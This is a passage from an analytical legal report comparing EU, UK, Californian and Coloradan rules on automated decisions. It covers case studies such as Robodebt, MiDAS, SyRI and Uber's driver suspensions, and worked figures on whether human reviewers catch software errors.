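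The Court held that people can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A formula doesn't meet that requirement, and neither does a description of every step in the calculation, because most people couldn't use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

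That suggestion is useful, but a company could abuse it. In the earlier example of the loan applicant with a stranger's default on her file, the lender could truthfully tell her that an income of $45,000 would have been enough for approval. She would learn how a change in her data would have affected the result, but she still wouldn't find the error. The Court's main test is more demanding because the lender would have to explain how it actually used her data, including the default. The test also seems to rule out explanations taken from a simpler model that imitates the real one and sometimes gets the reasons wrong. American lenders can disclose less, because they may name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision.

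Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The Court accepted that trade secrets deserve protection but held that a company cannot refuse an explanation simply by claiming one. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Cofone and Strandburg similarly suggested that an auditor could see details that cheats might exploit.

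The judgment ties the explanation to the rights in Article 22(3), since a person needs to understand a decision before she can usefully give her view of it or contest it. A company therefore can't offer the explanation in place of human review, because the explanation is meant to help her use that review. Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation is similar.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

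In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The first would replace the right that opens the article with a rule allowing a consequential decision to rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applied. The second would let a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

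EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It feared that automation would become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

A ban with exceptions ("no, unless") and a permission with conditions ("yes, but only if") can cover exactly the same decisions, so the objection to the new opening is weaker than it sounds. The new wording would matter mainly because judges tend to interpret exceptions to a ban narrowly. The change to the contract exception matters more. The platform with 600 flagged accounts could no longer lose the argument just because a dispatcher could have checked them. The Commission would have asked companies to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but not to compare those systems with human review.

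One argument for the change is that a human could in theory make almost any decision, so the contract exception would cover almost nothing if that possibility always defeated necessity. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the change the most useful clarification in the Commission's rewrite of the article. A compromise would be to ask whether a human could make the decision at a reasonable cost and speed. An online lender that answers within a minute might then qualify for the exception, but the delivery platform probably wouldn't.

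The governments of the member states, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, at first rejected the change. The Council's draft of February 2026 deleted it and left Article 22 as it was, according to both EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* and *Datenschutz-Reform*, a report on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

By May, the draft article in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) had restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. It keeps the three exceptions and the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision. Barczentewicz notes that the point about contracts now appears only in a recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles of an EU law. Recitals can influence how courts interpret a law but don't bind them, so a platform could cite the recital in its defence and a court could still find that the platform had no need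 to automate.

Under the May draft, the European Data Protection Board would also write guidelines on when Article 22 allows such decisions. Barczentewicz thinks this would give too much power to regulators who read the GDPR too strictly. Couriers might disagree, since the Board already doubts that workers can freely consent to much of what their employers ask.

The Council adopted its negotiating position, document ST 14756/2026, on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarize its provisions on personal data, cookies and AI training, but neither mentions Article 22. The May wording may have survived, but the summaries don't confirm it, especially since the Council went through at least one more draft in June, according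 to the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026).

The European Parliament hadn't adopted a position by then. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a joint draft that two of its committees published in June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. But the whole Parliament may not follow them. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* cites an assessment by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, that most centre-right members have favoured looser digital rules, while the centre-left has tried to keep the existing ones. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the current Article 22 and both judgments continue to apply.

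### Britain reverses the starting point

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A company may now make most consequential decisions by software alone without relying on a contract, a statute or the person's consent. It still needs one of the ordinary grounds for using personal data, but that can be its own legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, if the person's interests don't outweigh it.

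In return, the company has to give the person four things:

- information about the decision;
- a chance to make representations, which means giving her side;
- human intervention, if she asks for it;
- a way to contest the decision.

Explicit consent still matters for sensitive data. A company that wants software to make a decision based on somebody's health needs that person's explicit consent, unless the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. British law relies on consent mostly where the data are most private, as EU law does in Article 22(4). An applicant who needs insurance may find it particularly hard to refuse consent to the use of such data.

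The change makes little difference to the roof loan. An EU bank can probably rely on the contract or the borrower's consent, and in both the EU and Britain she can ask for human review afterwards. The change matters much more for a credit agency like SCHUFA, which has no contract with the people it scores. In the EU, it needs their consent or a statute that allows the decision. In Britain, it may be able to rely on its own legitimate interest. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

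The courier would also fare differently in Britain, where her platform could close her account automatically, e-mail her about the decision and invite her to reply. If a dispatcher read her explanation about the closed bridge three days later and reinstated her, the platform might have provided every required safeguard, even though she had lost three days' income. The Act entitles her to a human who can correct the decision, but doesn't require human involvement before it takes effect.

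The British rules have much in common with Huq's view, because they don't treat the absence of a human as a wrong in itself. But he wanted to replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, and the four safeguards don't include any standard of accuracy. Any such standard has to come from more general duties, such as the duty to use personal data fairly.

Some details are still unsettled, because a minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and the ICO's 2026 guidance on the new rules is a draft. If an employee's glance at each case were enough to meet the definition, the decision would no longer be fully automated, and the company would owe the person none of the four safeguards.

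### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. California has come closest, and its regulations under the state's consumer privacy act took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on that use. Those rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care in which software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They protect employees and independent contractors as well as customers, so they could cover a courier whose account a large platform closes.

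Before using the software, a business has to give people a notice that explains what the software is for, how it works, what data affect the result and how the business would decide about someone who opted out. People can later ask how the software reached a decision about them. They can also opt out, and the business then has to decide some other way.

Under an opt-out rule, software can make decisions about anyone who ignores the notice, without their consent. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR would work the same way if it gave people only a right to object. The people most likely to opt out are therefore those who read notices and know what they might lose.

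The business can also avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who considers what they submit and has the authority to change the decision. Many businesses will probably prefer this because it can leave staff with less to review. Suppose a platform has 10,000 couriers and closes 200 accounts a month. If 60 of those couriers appeal, its staff read 60 files. If 2,000 couriers opted out instead, staff would have to look for fraud among all 2,000 without letting the software decide.

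An opt-out and an appeal protect people from different things. The courier who opts out won't lose her account because software misreads a detour, whereas with an appeal she loses it first and may get it back. If she objects to software judging her at all, an appeal comes too late. If she mainly wants somebody to hear about the bridge, an appeal may serve her better, because she doesn't have to foresee the problem when she signs up. But the business decides which of the two she gets.

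Two further exceptions depend on how well the software works. One covers software that assesses applicants for a job or a university place, and the other covers software that allocates work and sets pay. In both cases, a business needn't offer an opt-out if the software does what the business uses it for and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Coglianese's claim to the better decision could justify such exceptions, though they don't require the software to do better than a human. The exceptions don't cover dismissal, which a separate California measure, SB 947, also addresses.

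The privacy act voids any contract term that waives a person's rights under the act, so a platform can't use its standard terms to remove couriers' right to appeal.

### Colorado moves the protection to the end

In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law that would have made companies manage the risks of "high-risk" AI systems and assess their impact before anyone complained. The legislature postponed it, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The 2024 law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

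The new law covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. It is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because the decision needn't be fully automated. The law may therefore cover a decision by a manager who relies on a score, and no one has to establish first whether the manager's involvement was meaningful.

According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), the new law requires companies to disclose their use of the technology, explain a decision that goes against someone, let that person correct their data, and provide meaningful human review. In exchange, it drops most of the old law's requirements for broad governance and impact assessments.

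Vredenburgh's idea of informed self-advocacy best explains such a law. The courier learns why she lost her account and tells someone who can respond that the police had closed the bridge. Together, these steps meet several of the conditions under which disclosure helped the refused loan applicant. But they can't make up for an opportunity lost before the review, such as a flat the landlord has let to another tenant.

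The new law also depends on people complaining, as New York's law on hiring software did. If a company's software treats night couriers worse than day couriers, the problem may go unnoticed unless enough night couriers ask for explanations and somebody compares them. Under the 2024 law, the company might have discovered the problem before using the software.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that an executive order by President Trump against state AI laws has made the law's future less certain.

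### The rules side by side

All four systems give people subject to consequential decisions some protection that a company can't replace with better notice or consent at sign-up. The systems differ mainly in whether the protection comes before or after the decision, and in how much the person has to do to get it. The EU also plans to go further for platform workers through its Platform Work Directive.

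| | What consent permits | What the company must disclose | What the person can't waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (current Article 22) | A fully automated decision, if consent is explicit; with safeguards, also one that uses sensitive data | That software decides, the logic involved and the likely consequences; on request, how it actually used her data | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and a way to contest, where the company relies on consent or a contract |
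| United Kingdom | Automated decisions that use sensitive data; most others need no consent | Information about the decision, besides the usual privacy notice | Representations, human intervention and a way to contest |
| California | Nothing extra: the company may proceed unless she can opt out and does | Before use, the purpose and workings of the software and her rights; on request, how it reached her result | Her rights under the privacy act, including whichever of the opt-out and the appeal applies |
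| Colorado (due in 2027) | Nothing extra: the duties don't turn on consent | Use of the technology and, after an adverse decision, an explanation | Untested: the law provides for correction and human review, but no court has yet ruled on a waiver |

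## Where has disclosure or consent been judged insufficient and redesign required?

California's privacy rules often let a business choose whether to offer people an opt-out before an automated decision or an appeal after it. The state adopted a stricter rule for dismissals on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947. The law forbids employers to let software alone dismiss an employee, even one who knew about the software and accepted it when taking the job.

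Other legislatures, courts and inquiries have reached similar conclusions about systems used in benefits, schools and health care. A useful comparison covers what each system decided, what people knew or had agreed to, why that wasn't enough, and what had to change.

### Dismissal by software in California

SB 947, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, covers systems that use data analysis or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, but this one sets its own date of 1 July 2027, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). From then on:

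- An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
- An employer that relies primarily on the system must direct a human to corroborate the decision.
- If that person can't corroborate the system's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

The employer must also send a notice after a decision that relies primarily on software. The notice must state that a human corroborated the output and name someone the employee can contact. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about her. The notice is required in addition to the human check and can't replace it.

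The unions and advocacy groups behind the bill worried about mistakes and abuse, which a notice wouldn't prevent. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), they cited a survey in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers, or 12% of the total, let it decide without human input. The survey came from ResumeBuilder, a company that helps people write CVs, so the figures are only a rough guide.

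An individual employee can't waive these protections, but a union can do so through a collective agreement that explicitly waives them, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. This makes sense because an employee who refuses to sign a waiver may lose the job, while a union can refuse on behalf of everyone or demand something in return.

It's less clear that SB 947 would help a courier who rode around a closed bridge. Suppose she is an employee, and a manager checks the software's finding of fraud by opening the same location data, which show that she took a longer route. The version of the bill that the committee considered in June required the reviewer to investigate independently, but the final text allows the reviewer to corroborate the output with the data that produced it. The courier could argue that confirming a detour doesn't corroborate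 an accusation of fraud. But although the law ensures that a person looks at her case, the manager has no duty to ask why she took the detour.

She may not have even that protection if she works through an app. The June version expressly covered independent contractors and the "deactivation" of their accounts. Later amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed deactivation from the main rules, according to the drafts compared in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Under Proposition 22, which California voters approved in 2020, most app-based drivers are contractors. The new law defines employment broadly enough for a lawyer to argue that it includes some of them, but a courier couldn't count on winning.

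The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", as the National Law Review (2026) points out. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness, because an employer there decides for itself how much weight its software carries. California deals with this better, because once somebody shows that software was used in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. But an employee who never learns about the software can't show that it was used, and an employer that denies relying primarily on it won't send her a notice.

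### Why the governor vetoed the earlier bill

A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 7, a broader bill by the same senator, Jerry McNerney. It would also have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Employers would have had to notify workers before using such systems and tell job applicants about them.

Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the bill restricted useful tools too much, for instance by stopping employers from using customer ratings as a system's main input. State senator Choi (2025) had similarly objected in a letter, *Veto Request*, that the bill covered low-risk systems and decisions in which a human also took part.

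The objection to wide notice duties has some merit. An employer might have had to send separate notices about software that plans shifts and software that recommends dismissals, and employees who received many of the first kind would probably have stopped reading before they got to the second. SB 947 dropped the advance notices and the duty to tell applicants, and it allows customer ratings, but it kept the human check.

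In California, a rule about how employers make decisions survived, but a broad duty to disclose did not. Employees can therefore no longer use an advance notice to avoid an employer whose software they distrust, which supporters of informed consent may regret. Evidence from New York suggests that few employees would have managed to do this, and many larger businesses will still have to give notice under the privacy regulations, which SB 947 leaves in place.

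### Which decisions a human must take under the Platform Work Directive

The European Union has made a stronger rule for people who work through apps. Under Article 10(5) of its Platform Work Directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker equally, "shall be taken by a human being".

The Directive covers the gap that Foodinho and Uber relied on when they let software suspend workers and involved staff later. It also applies to self-employed couriers, who may fall outside SB 947. It requires a human to make the decision, which sounds more demanding than corroborating one that software has proposed. But it doesn't specify how much thought this requires, so a platform might still claim that an employee who clicks "approve" has made the decision.

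The rule still lets software make some decisions about workers, such as refusing to pay a courier for a delivery, unless the refusal is as damaging as a suspension. The platform must give written reasons for a refusal of pay, as for a suspension, by the day it takes effect. The courier can ask for a review and must get a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or giving it up.

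The Directive also requires a good deal of disclosure. By her first working day, a courier must know what kinds of data the software uses, how much weight the main factors carry and on what grounds the platform may suspend her. EU lawmakers plainly didn't think this information made it acceptable for software to suspend her.

They were even more sceptical about consent. According to Recital 39 of the Directive, a platform worker's consent to the use of her personal data "cannot be assumed to be freely given", because she often can't refuse without harming her position, so platforms shouldn't use consent as their basis for processing it. This is only a recital, and the articles on automated management don't repeat it, but Article 10(5) requires a human decision and has no exception for workers who agree to do without one. Article 7 bans platforms from collecting data about a courier while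 she is off duty, reading her private conversations or analysing her emotional state, and it has no exception for consent either.

Those bans partly address the courier's objection that the company had no right to this power over her. A platform can still track her throughout a delivery, but it must stop when she goes home. It must also consult workers' representatives, where there are any, before introducing such a system or substantially changing it.

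A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft law. A courier in Berlin therefore generally can't enforce Article 10(5) against a private platform yet, and must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

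### What the drivers in Amsterdam won

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled together on several claims by drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola. Uber had closed its drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Ola's software gave drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, which affected the work they were offered.

The drivers had accepted the companies' terms and received standard messages, some of which accused them of fraud without saying what they had done. The court found this insufficient. It was not persuaded by Uber's claim that humans in Kraków had checked the decisions, so it treated the account closures as automated and held that the drivers were entitled to know the main factors behind them. It also rejected the companies' attempts to withhold that information as a trade secret.

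However, the drivers mostly won information. They had based much of their case on the right to see their data and learn the logic of automated decisions, so the court ordered the companies to explain those decisions. The order proved difficult to enforce. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber still hadn't properly explained the closure of two drivers' accounts, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

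The rulings are therefore weaker evidence for redesign than the finding about Kraków suggests. They established that symbolic human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22, but left the drivers to use the explanations in a further dispute. The Dutch regulator's later fine over Uber's suspensions addressed the lack of human involvement more directly.

### Australia's letters about averaged income

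Governments have made the same mistake on a larger scale, and two of the worst cases involved a great many letters. One is the Australian scheme that spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, which became known as Robodebt. It began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. In outline, it worked like this:

1. The welfare department compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that people had declared each fortnight while claiming benefits.
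2. Where the figures didn't match, it wrote to the person and asked her to check her income online.
3. If she didn't reply, or couldn't produce old payslips, the software divided her yearly income equally among the fortnights.
4. It recalculated her benefits and sent her a bill, often with a 10% recovery fee.

Averaging credits the woman who lost her job halfway through the year with A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. If, to simplify the real rules, her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight, she would appear to have been overpaid by A$450 each fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. With the fee, she would get a bill for A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

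Before Robodebt, staff investigating an income mismatch could ask a welfare recipient's employer when it had paid them. Under the scheme, the department largely stopped doing this and left recipients to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with five-year-old payslips. This reversed the burden of proof, which normally falls on the government.

Australia's Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the early letters left out the number of the scheme's dedicated helpline and didn't properly explain averaging. A person might log in, see the correct total for the year and confirm it, without realising that the department's software would then spread it across the year, including fortnights when she had earned nothing, and produce a false record of her income.

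The government improved its Robodebt letters and sent some by registered post, but it kept averaging people's incomes until November 2019. The scheme is therefore an unusually clear test of whether better notice is enough. Clearer letters must have helped some people find their payslips in time, but they couldn't make the method lawful, because benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight and an average doesn't show that. The government conceded this in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case, and the court declared her debt invalid.

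By the time the court approved a settlement in 2021, the government had admitted wrongly claiming about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before any letter went out, that averaging didn't fit the law.

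The Commission still recommended more disclosure, with the government telling people in plain language when it automates decisions and letting independent experts examine the rules. It also called for a legal framework for automated decisions, a clear way to have them reviewed, and a body with the power to audit them. Averaging had already stopped by the time the Commission made these recommendations.

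### Michigan's questionnaires about fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it let the software decide on its own that people had committed fraud. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread income evenly, in this case over the weeks of a quarter, and treated the resulting mismatch as a sign of dishonesty.

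The agency then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information. People had ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, sometimes years earlier. If someone didn't answer, the software automatically classified the case as fraud. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so an alleged $1,000 overpayment could become a $5,000 debt before interest. The agency collected these debts by taking people's tax refunds and part of their wages.

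The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period:

| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Findings of fraud that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Software with some human involvement | 31,206 | 44% |

Some of these people had been overpaid by mistake and still had to repay the money, so the figures measure false accusations of fraud, not false debts. The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much the staff improved the results. Even when staff were involved, the agency was wrong about fraud more than four times in ten.

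In 2019 a federal appeals court, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, allowed some of the accused to sue over the lack of adequate notice and a hearing before the agency took their money. Better notice would have helped more here than in Australia, because a questionnaire that reached people at home and explained the accusation would have let many of them deny it. But better notice wouldn't have justified treating silence as proof of fraud, because a person who doesn't answer may have moved.

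The Michigan agency agreed to review its automated fraud findings in a settlement of a separate federal lawsuit, and the legislature amended the law in 2017. To find fraud, an employee must now examine the facts and independently decide that the claimant acted intentionally, rather than rely only on a discrepancy found by a computer.

In both countries the letter helped cause the harm. It set a deadline, after which the agency could treat anyone who hadn't replied as having no answer. The refused loan applicant used a similar notice to correct a mistake in her file, but the lender had never treated her failure to reply as an admission.

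### A risk model that nobody could check

Robodebt would have been unlawful even if the government had published every detail of it. In other cases, secrecy was a large part of the problem, so it's less obvious that disclosure would have been insufficient.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It could combine 17 categories of data, including records about work, housing, debts and benefits, and produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating. SyRI didn't stop anyone's benefits, and an official still had to investigate, so its reports weren't fully automated decisions in the usual sense. The court that considered SyRI left open whether they fell under Article 22.

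Residents had not agreed to the analysis of their data. The government announced each project in its official gazette but didn't tell individuals that it had analysed their data, even when a report named them. They could ask whether they appeared in the register of reports, but few would think to. The government kept the risk factors and the model secret because it feared that people would adjust their behaviour.

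In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason to use new technology. But the law allowed the government to combine a lot of personal data, and neither the court nor the people concerned could check how the model worked. The government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, which created a risk of discrimination that nobody outside the government could rule out. The government stopped using the system and didn't appeal.

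Disclosure might have fixed some of SyRI's problems. If the government had published the model, or at least let an independent body examine it, the court could have judged whether it discriminated. Cofone and Strandburg suggest showing an auditor the details that cheats might exploit, which would have addressed the government's worry about gaming. But a better notice to residents would not have resolved the court's concerns about the amount of data or the lack of a thorough independent check before each project.

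### Teachers and a secret score

The school district in Houston, Texas, used software called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could refuse to renew a teacher's contract because of low scores. Principals and the school board took part in these decisions, so they weren't fully automated either.

Teachers received their scores and a general description of the method, but not the source code or data needed to recalculate a score, because the software company treated its method as a trade secret. Even an expert for the teachers' union, who had limited access during the lawsuit, couldn't reproduce the results.

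The judge ruled in May 2017 that the union's claim of unfair procedure could go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. He didn't think this entitled them to the company's secrets. If the district's policy was incompatible with due process, he wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

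The district had also admitted that it wouldn't necessarily correct a score after finding an error. Each teacher's score depended on other teachers' scores, so correcting one could mean rerunning the whole analysis and changing everyone's results. Publishing the code would have let a teacher prove that her score was wrong, but that would have been little use if the district then didn't correct it.

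The union lost its separate argument that the scores were so unreliable that using them was irrational. The judge held that a government may use a fairly blunt method for a legitimate purpose. The decision therefore depended on whether a teacher could check and challenge her score, and much less on how good the method was. Vredenburgh, who wants people to be able to argue with the rules they live under, would approve of much of the decision.

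In Loomis the year before, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had decided that written cautions were enough. Houston's policy of acting on low scores may partly explain the difference, but it's still odd that a secret score could be harder to defend when a teaching contract is at stake than when prison is.

### Who may refuse treatment

Health insurers in the United States often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. Software can approve or refuse these requests in seconds. Patients have usually agreed to this review as part of their insurance, and insurers must give reasons for a refusal and explain how to appeal.

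KFF, a health research organisation, found that people with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023. Some who didn't appeal may have known the insurer was right, and others may have been too ill to argue. An appeal can also succeed too late, after a patient has gone three weeks without a treatment she needed at once.

California's SB 1120, a 2024 law in force since January 2025, allows software to help review requests for care, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such refusals "wholly or partly". An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually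 and use independent judgement.

None of these laws stops software from approving a treatment. This seems right, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can leave somebody in pain. Automatic approval also means patients with the simplest cases don't have to wait for a doctor.

Allowing only clinicians to refuse claims may achieve little if they don't read the files. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process only sped up payment for routine tests. If the figure is right, doctors signed the refusals with almost no thought. Arizona presumably asks for individual review to prevent this.

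### Would better notice have been enough?

All these decisions could seriously harm someone. In every case the organisation could say it had told people something, but that information usually gave them no good way to prevent the harm. The remedies mostly apply to decisions that go against someone, such as a dismissal, an accusation of fraud or a refusal of care. None required a human to approve a benefit payment or a decision to keep a courier on.

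The cases differ in what was wrong, and therefore in how much disclosure could have done.

| Case | Main defect | Would better disclosure have cured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals and account closures | People lose their income before anybody has checked | No |
| Uber and Ola | No real human decision, and no proper reasons | Only the lack of reasons |
| Robodebt | An average can't show what somebody earned in a fortnight | No |
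| MiDAS | Silence and mismatched records counted as fraud | Partly, because more people could have replied |
| SyRI | Nobody could check the model, and it used a great deal of data | Partly, if an independent body had seen the model |
| Houston | Teachers couldn't check their scores or get them corrected | Partly, if the district had also corrected errors |
| Refusals of care | Delay can do harm, and few people appeal | Mostly no |

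Few of these cases show that it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide. The Australian and Michigan schemes made a huge number of false claims, and even Huq would condemn them. The courts in the Houston and SyRI cases objected to systems that nobody could check. Only the Platform Work Directive comes close to establishing that people are owed a human decision whatever the result, since it protects a courier who cheated as much as one who didn't. But lawmakers justified that protection by citing the serious effects on workers, so they may simply have expected humans to prevent mistakes.

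Businesses object that such rules slow down good decisions as well as bad ones. Opponents of SB 947, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill would raise costs, expose small employers to lawsuits and discourage tools that could reduce bias. The final law requires less of employers than the June version they opposed, but any human check still takes time.

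How much this matters depends on how often the software is right. If a human check delays each closure by three days at the platform whose software flags 600 accounts a month, each cheat costs the platform another $90, at $30 a day. Without the check, each honest courier would lose $270, at $90 a day for the three days before she got her account back. If 420 of the 600 are cheats, the delay costs the platform $37,800 and the check saves honest couriers $48,600. If 570 are cheats, the delay costs $51,300 and the check saves only $8,100. The platform also has to pay somebody to do the checking.

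These invented figures leave out honest couriers who would never have got their accounts back, and they treat a dollar of a company's money as equal to a dollar of somebody's rent. Still, the objection gets stronger as the software improves, and a rule that applies regardless of accuracy gives a careful platform no reward for improving. Limiting the rule to harmful decisions reduces the burden, because software can still approve loans, treatments and benefits immediately.

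That doesn't help when the harmful decision is urgent. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has attacked her, the platform has good reason to suspend him at once. Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies, so the platform would need someone on duty to make the decision.

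## Which redesigns work better than disclosure, and is a human reviewer enough?

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend a courier. That helps an honest courier only if the person disagrees with the software when it is wrong.

### What happens to 198 honest couriers

A platform has 10,000 couriers, and 100 of them are committing fraud. Its software flags 90 of those 100, along with 2% of the 9,900 honest couriers, or 198 people. More than two-thirds of its 288 flags are wrong, because honest couriers far outnumber dishonest ones.

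If the platform closes every flagged account and relies on the consent couriers gave at sign-up, all 198 honest couriers lose their work. Their consent may affect what the platform owes them, but it doesn't make the software more accurate.

Now suppose the platform sends everyone it locks out a notice with a right of appeal. If 20% of the honest couriers appeal (about 40 people) and 80% of those win, about 32 get their accounts back and the other 166 stay locked out.

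A dispatcher could instead check every flag before the account closes. If she catches 70% of the false flags, about 139 honest couriers keep working and 59 lose their accounts. If she approves almost every flag and catches only 5% of the false ones, 188 lose their accounts, more than with appeals.

| What the platform does | Honest couriers left without an account | Cheats removed |
|---|---|---|
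| Relies on consent at sign-up | 198 | 90 |
| Adds a notice and an appeal | 166 | 90 |
| Has a careful reviewer check before closure | 59 | 81 |
| Has a hasty reviewer check before closure | 188 | 90 |

These figures assume that no cheat wins an appeal and that the hasty reviewer clears none. The careful reviewer wrongly clears 10% of the 90 cheats, so nine go on cheating, along with the ten the software missed. She saves about 15 honest couriers for each cheat she clears. Her reviews also cost money, since 288 files at 20 minutes each take 96 hours.

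The table flatters the appeal, because the 32 couriers who win have already lost income while they waited.

### If more couriers appealed

The appeal rate of 20% is a guess, and some of these results, such as whether a right of appeal beats a rubber stamp, depend heavily on it. The true rate could be much lower, as it was for the refused health insurance claims that KFF studied. If only 1% of the honest couriers appeal, about two get their accounts back, and even the hasty reviewer restores more. Once more than 6.25% appeal, she restores fewer than the appeals do, because 80% of 6.25% is 5%.

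The careful reviewer's advantage over appeals is much more secure, because appeals would restore as many accounts as she saves only if 87.5% of the honest couriers appealed. The platform could also let the 59 she misses appeal. At the original rates, about 50 would still be without accounts, although their appeals would probably be harder to win.

### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

The difference between 59 and 188 comes entirely from how often the reviewer recognises a false flag. Recent experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers are usually careful.

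Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen job applicants. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. A simulated AI recommended some of the applicants, favouring one group to varying degrees. For high-status jobs, participants without advice chose mostly White applicants about 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White applicants, and fell to 9% when it recommended only Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants. Some participants shifted towards the advice even though they thought it was poor.

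The qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without passing over anyone better. A dispatcher who checks a fraud flag has to find out whether there was fraud, and may be harder to sway. On the other hand, four minutes is much longer than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refusal.

Reviewers also correct fewer mistakes when correcting them takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to fix the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A platform could unintentionally produce the same effect by letting a dispatcher approve a closure with one click but requiring her to write a report to stop it.

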